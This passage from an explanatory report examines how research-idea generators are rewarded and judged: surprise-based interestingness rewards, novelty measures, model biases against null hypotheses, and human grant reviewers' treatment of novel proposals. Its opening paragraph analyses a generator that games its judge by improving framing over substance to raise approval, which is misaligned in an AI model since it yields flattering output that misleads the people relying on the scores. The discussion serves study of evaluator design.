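The sudden switches come from assuming that every unit of effort raises the score by the same amount. With diminishing returns, the generator would usually divide its effort between value and framing. Real training can also improve framing without reducing value. In Zhou's experiment, accuracy stayed roughly level as approval rose. After the judge was repaired, experts preferred the ideas from Salimi and colleagues' trained generator for novelty and expected effectiveness. The calculation shows which strategy scores highest when framing raises the score with less effort than value does, but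 a generator may not find that strategy.

### Whether interestingness can be value-neutral

A formula for surprise or information seems neutral because it does not specify which subjects are important. The reward in *AutoDiscovery* has some of this appeal because it measures changes in belief rather than relying on disputed judgments of what is interesting.

The reward still depends on the developers' choices. They decided to measure surprise against a language model's beliefs and set the threshold for what counts as a surprise. They also chose the datasets, partly for their connection to leading publications. The formula gives a surprise the same reward in every dataset, including those named "hurricane", "mortgage" and "soccer".

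Rewarding all information equally is itself a judgment about importance. Suppose one experiment would settle whether a drug works, and another would reveal the colours of three doors, each equally likely to be red or blue. If the drug is as likely to work as not, the drug experiment provides 1 bit and the door experiment provides 3. A reward that counts every bit equally is therefore three times as large for the doors. For the drug experiment to earn more, the designer has to give its bit more than three times the weight of a bit about the doors.

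The repairs involve similar choices. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module is designed to ignore leaves in a breeze, which suits an agent in a maze but not one that studies wind. OMNI treated changes in number as boring, while its successor kept some of them as useful practice. Salimi and colleagues took highly rated conference papers as their standard. Instructions to judges contain such choices too. *InsightPro* (2026) presents a system for generating research ideas, and its judges may not lower an idea's soundness score merely because the idea would be expensive to carry out, though a small laboratory might want a different rule.

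These are often technical decisions, and results can show which ones are right. In the hard enclosed maze, novelty search succeeded far more often when it described robots by their final position than when it described them by their distance from the goal. A designer who wants robots to reach the goal doesn't need a theory of value to choose between the two. Whether an agent can learn to predict a screen is also a question of fact, and an experiment can show whether a repaired reward function still rewards watching it.

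The reply works when people agree on the outcome and can observe it. It works less well when they want different things from research. *InsightPro* measures novelty in more than one way. *Conceptual novelty* is whether an idea offers an inspiring new perspective, judged without a literature search. *Literature novelty* is what the idea's method adds to a set of related papers. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra scored ideas from three of the systems tested.

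| System | Conceptual novelty (0–5) | Literature novelty (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| CoI | 3.84 | 52.8 |
| IdeaScientist | 3.76 | 53.8 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3.71 | 56.5 |

The two measures rank the systems in opposite orders. The differences are small, and a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked AutoResearchClaw first on both. If a larger test confirmed the reversal, the better system would depend on whether the user wanted a fresh perspective or an unpublished method.

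A language model may also pick up values from the literature it was trained on. Bao and colleagues found that models proposed *null hypotheses*, which predict that an effect is absent, even more rarely than scientists did. For 90.6% of the papers in which scientists had proposed a null hypothesis, no model proposed one. This is possibly because scientists publish positive findings more readily, so the training data contain fewer null results. The finding is about what models propose, but a model used as a judge could have learned a similar preference from the same literature.

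Fixes for noise are mostly technical once the designer has decided what the agent should learn about. But excluding trivia requires the designer to decide what is worth learning, because the agent can learn trivia just as well as anything else.

### Human reviewers and novel proposals

Expert peer review doesn't provide a neutral standard either. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores in total. Applicants and reviewers didn't know each other's identities.

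The researchers ranked proposals by novelty, which they measured using the standard keywords that librarians use to index medical papers. A proposal's novelty was the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a published paper. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 20 of them were new, its novelty would be about 30%.

The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel ones, after adjustments for topic, format and the author's publication record. The most novel fifth accounted for most of the difference. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty.

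This is weaker evidence of a bias against novelty than the random assignment might suggest. Boudreau and colleagues could randomly assign reviewers, but not novelty. The estimate uses only 689 scores, about 14 for each of roughly 50 proposals. Without the adjustments, the difference was only 0.25 points and could easily be due to chance. The researchers think that experts misjudge ideas outside established knowledge, but they cannot rule out that highly novel proposals are worth less on average, because they had no measure of the proposals' true quality. They note that quality is hard to establish even after the research is finished.

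Another finding has stronger support because reviewers were assigned at random. They scored proposals about one point lower when the subject was closest to their own expertise than when it was furthest away. Ranking each proposal by its closest expert's score, instead of its average score, moved it by about 32 places. The choice of reviewer can therefore decide which project gets funded, even when the procedures are careful.

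Other studies found that people favour novelty. In the first Stanford study, reviewers' overall scores rose strongly with their novelty ratings. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which human selectors favoured proposals that people had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o did not. These studies used people's ratings of novelty, whereas Boudreau and colleagues counted unusual keyword pairs. People may like ideas that seem new to them but still give lower scores to ideas that combine unfamiliar subjects.

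Human and automated reviewers also have the same difficulty checking novelty. *PRISM* found that, for both, claims that a work was novel had better support from the literature than claims that it was not. A failed search counts as evidence of novelty, but a reviewer has to find a specific earlier paper to show that a work is not novel.

When Bao and colleagues asked scientists which machine-generated hypotheses they would pursue, a hypothesis's probability of being true had an estimated effect on their choices about two and a half times that of its novelty. The scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, although they rated those as less novel. A judge trained on what scientists would pursue would therefore favour different ideas from one trained on what they consider new.
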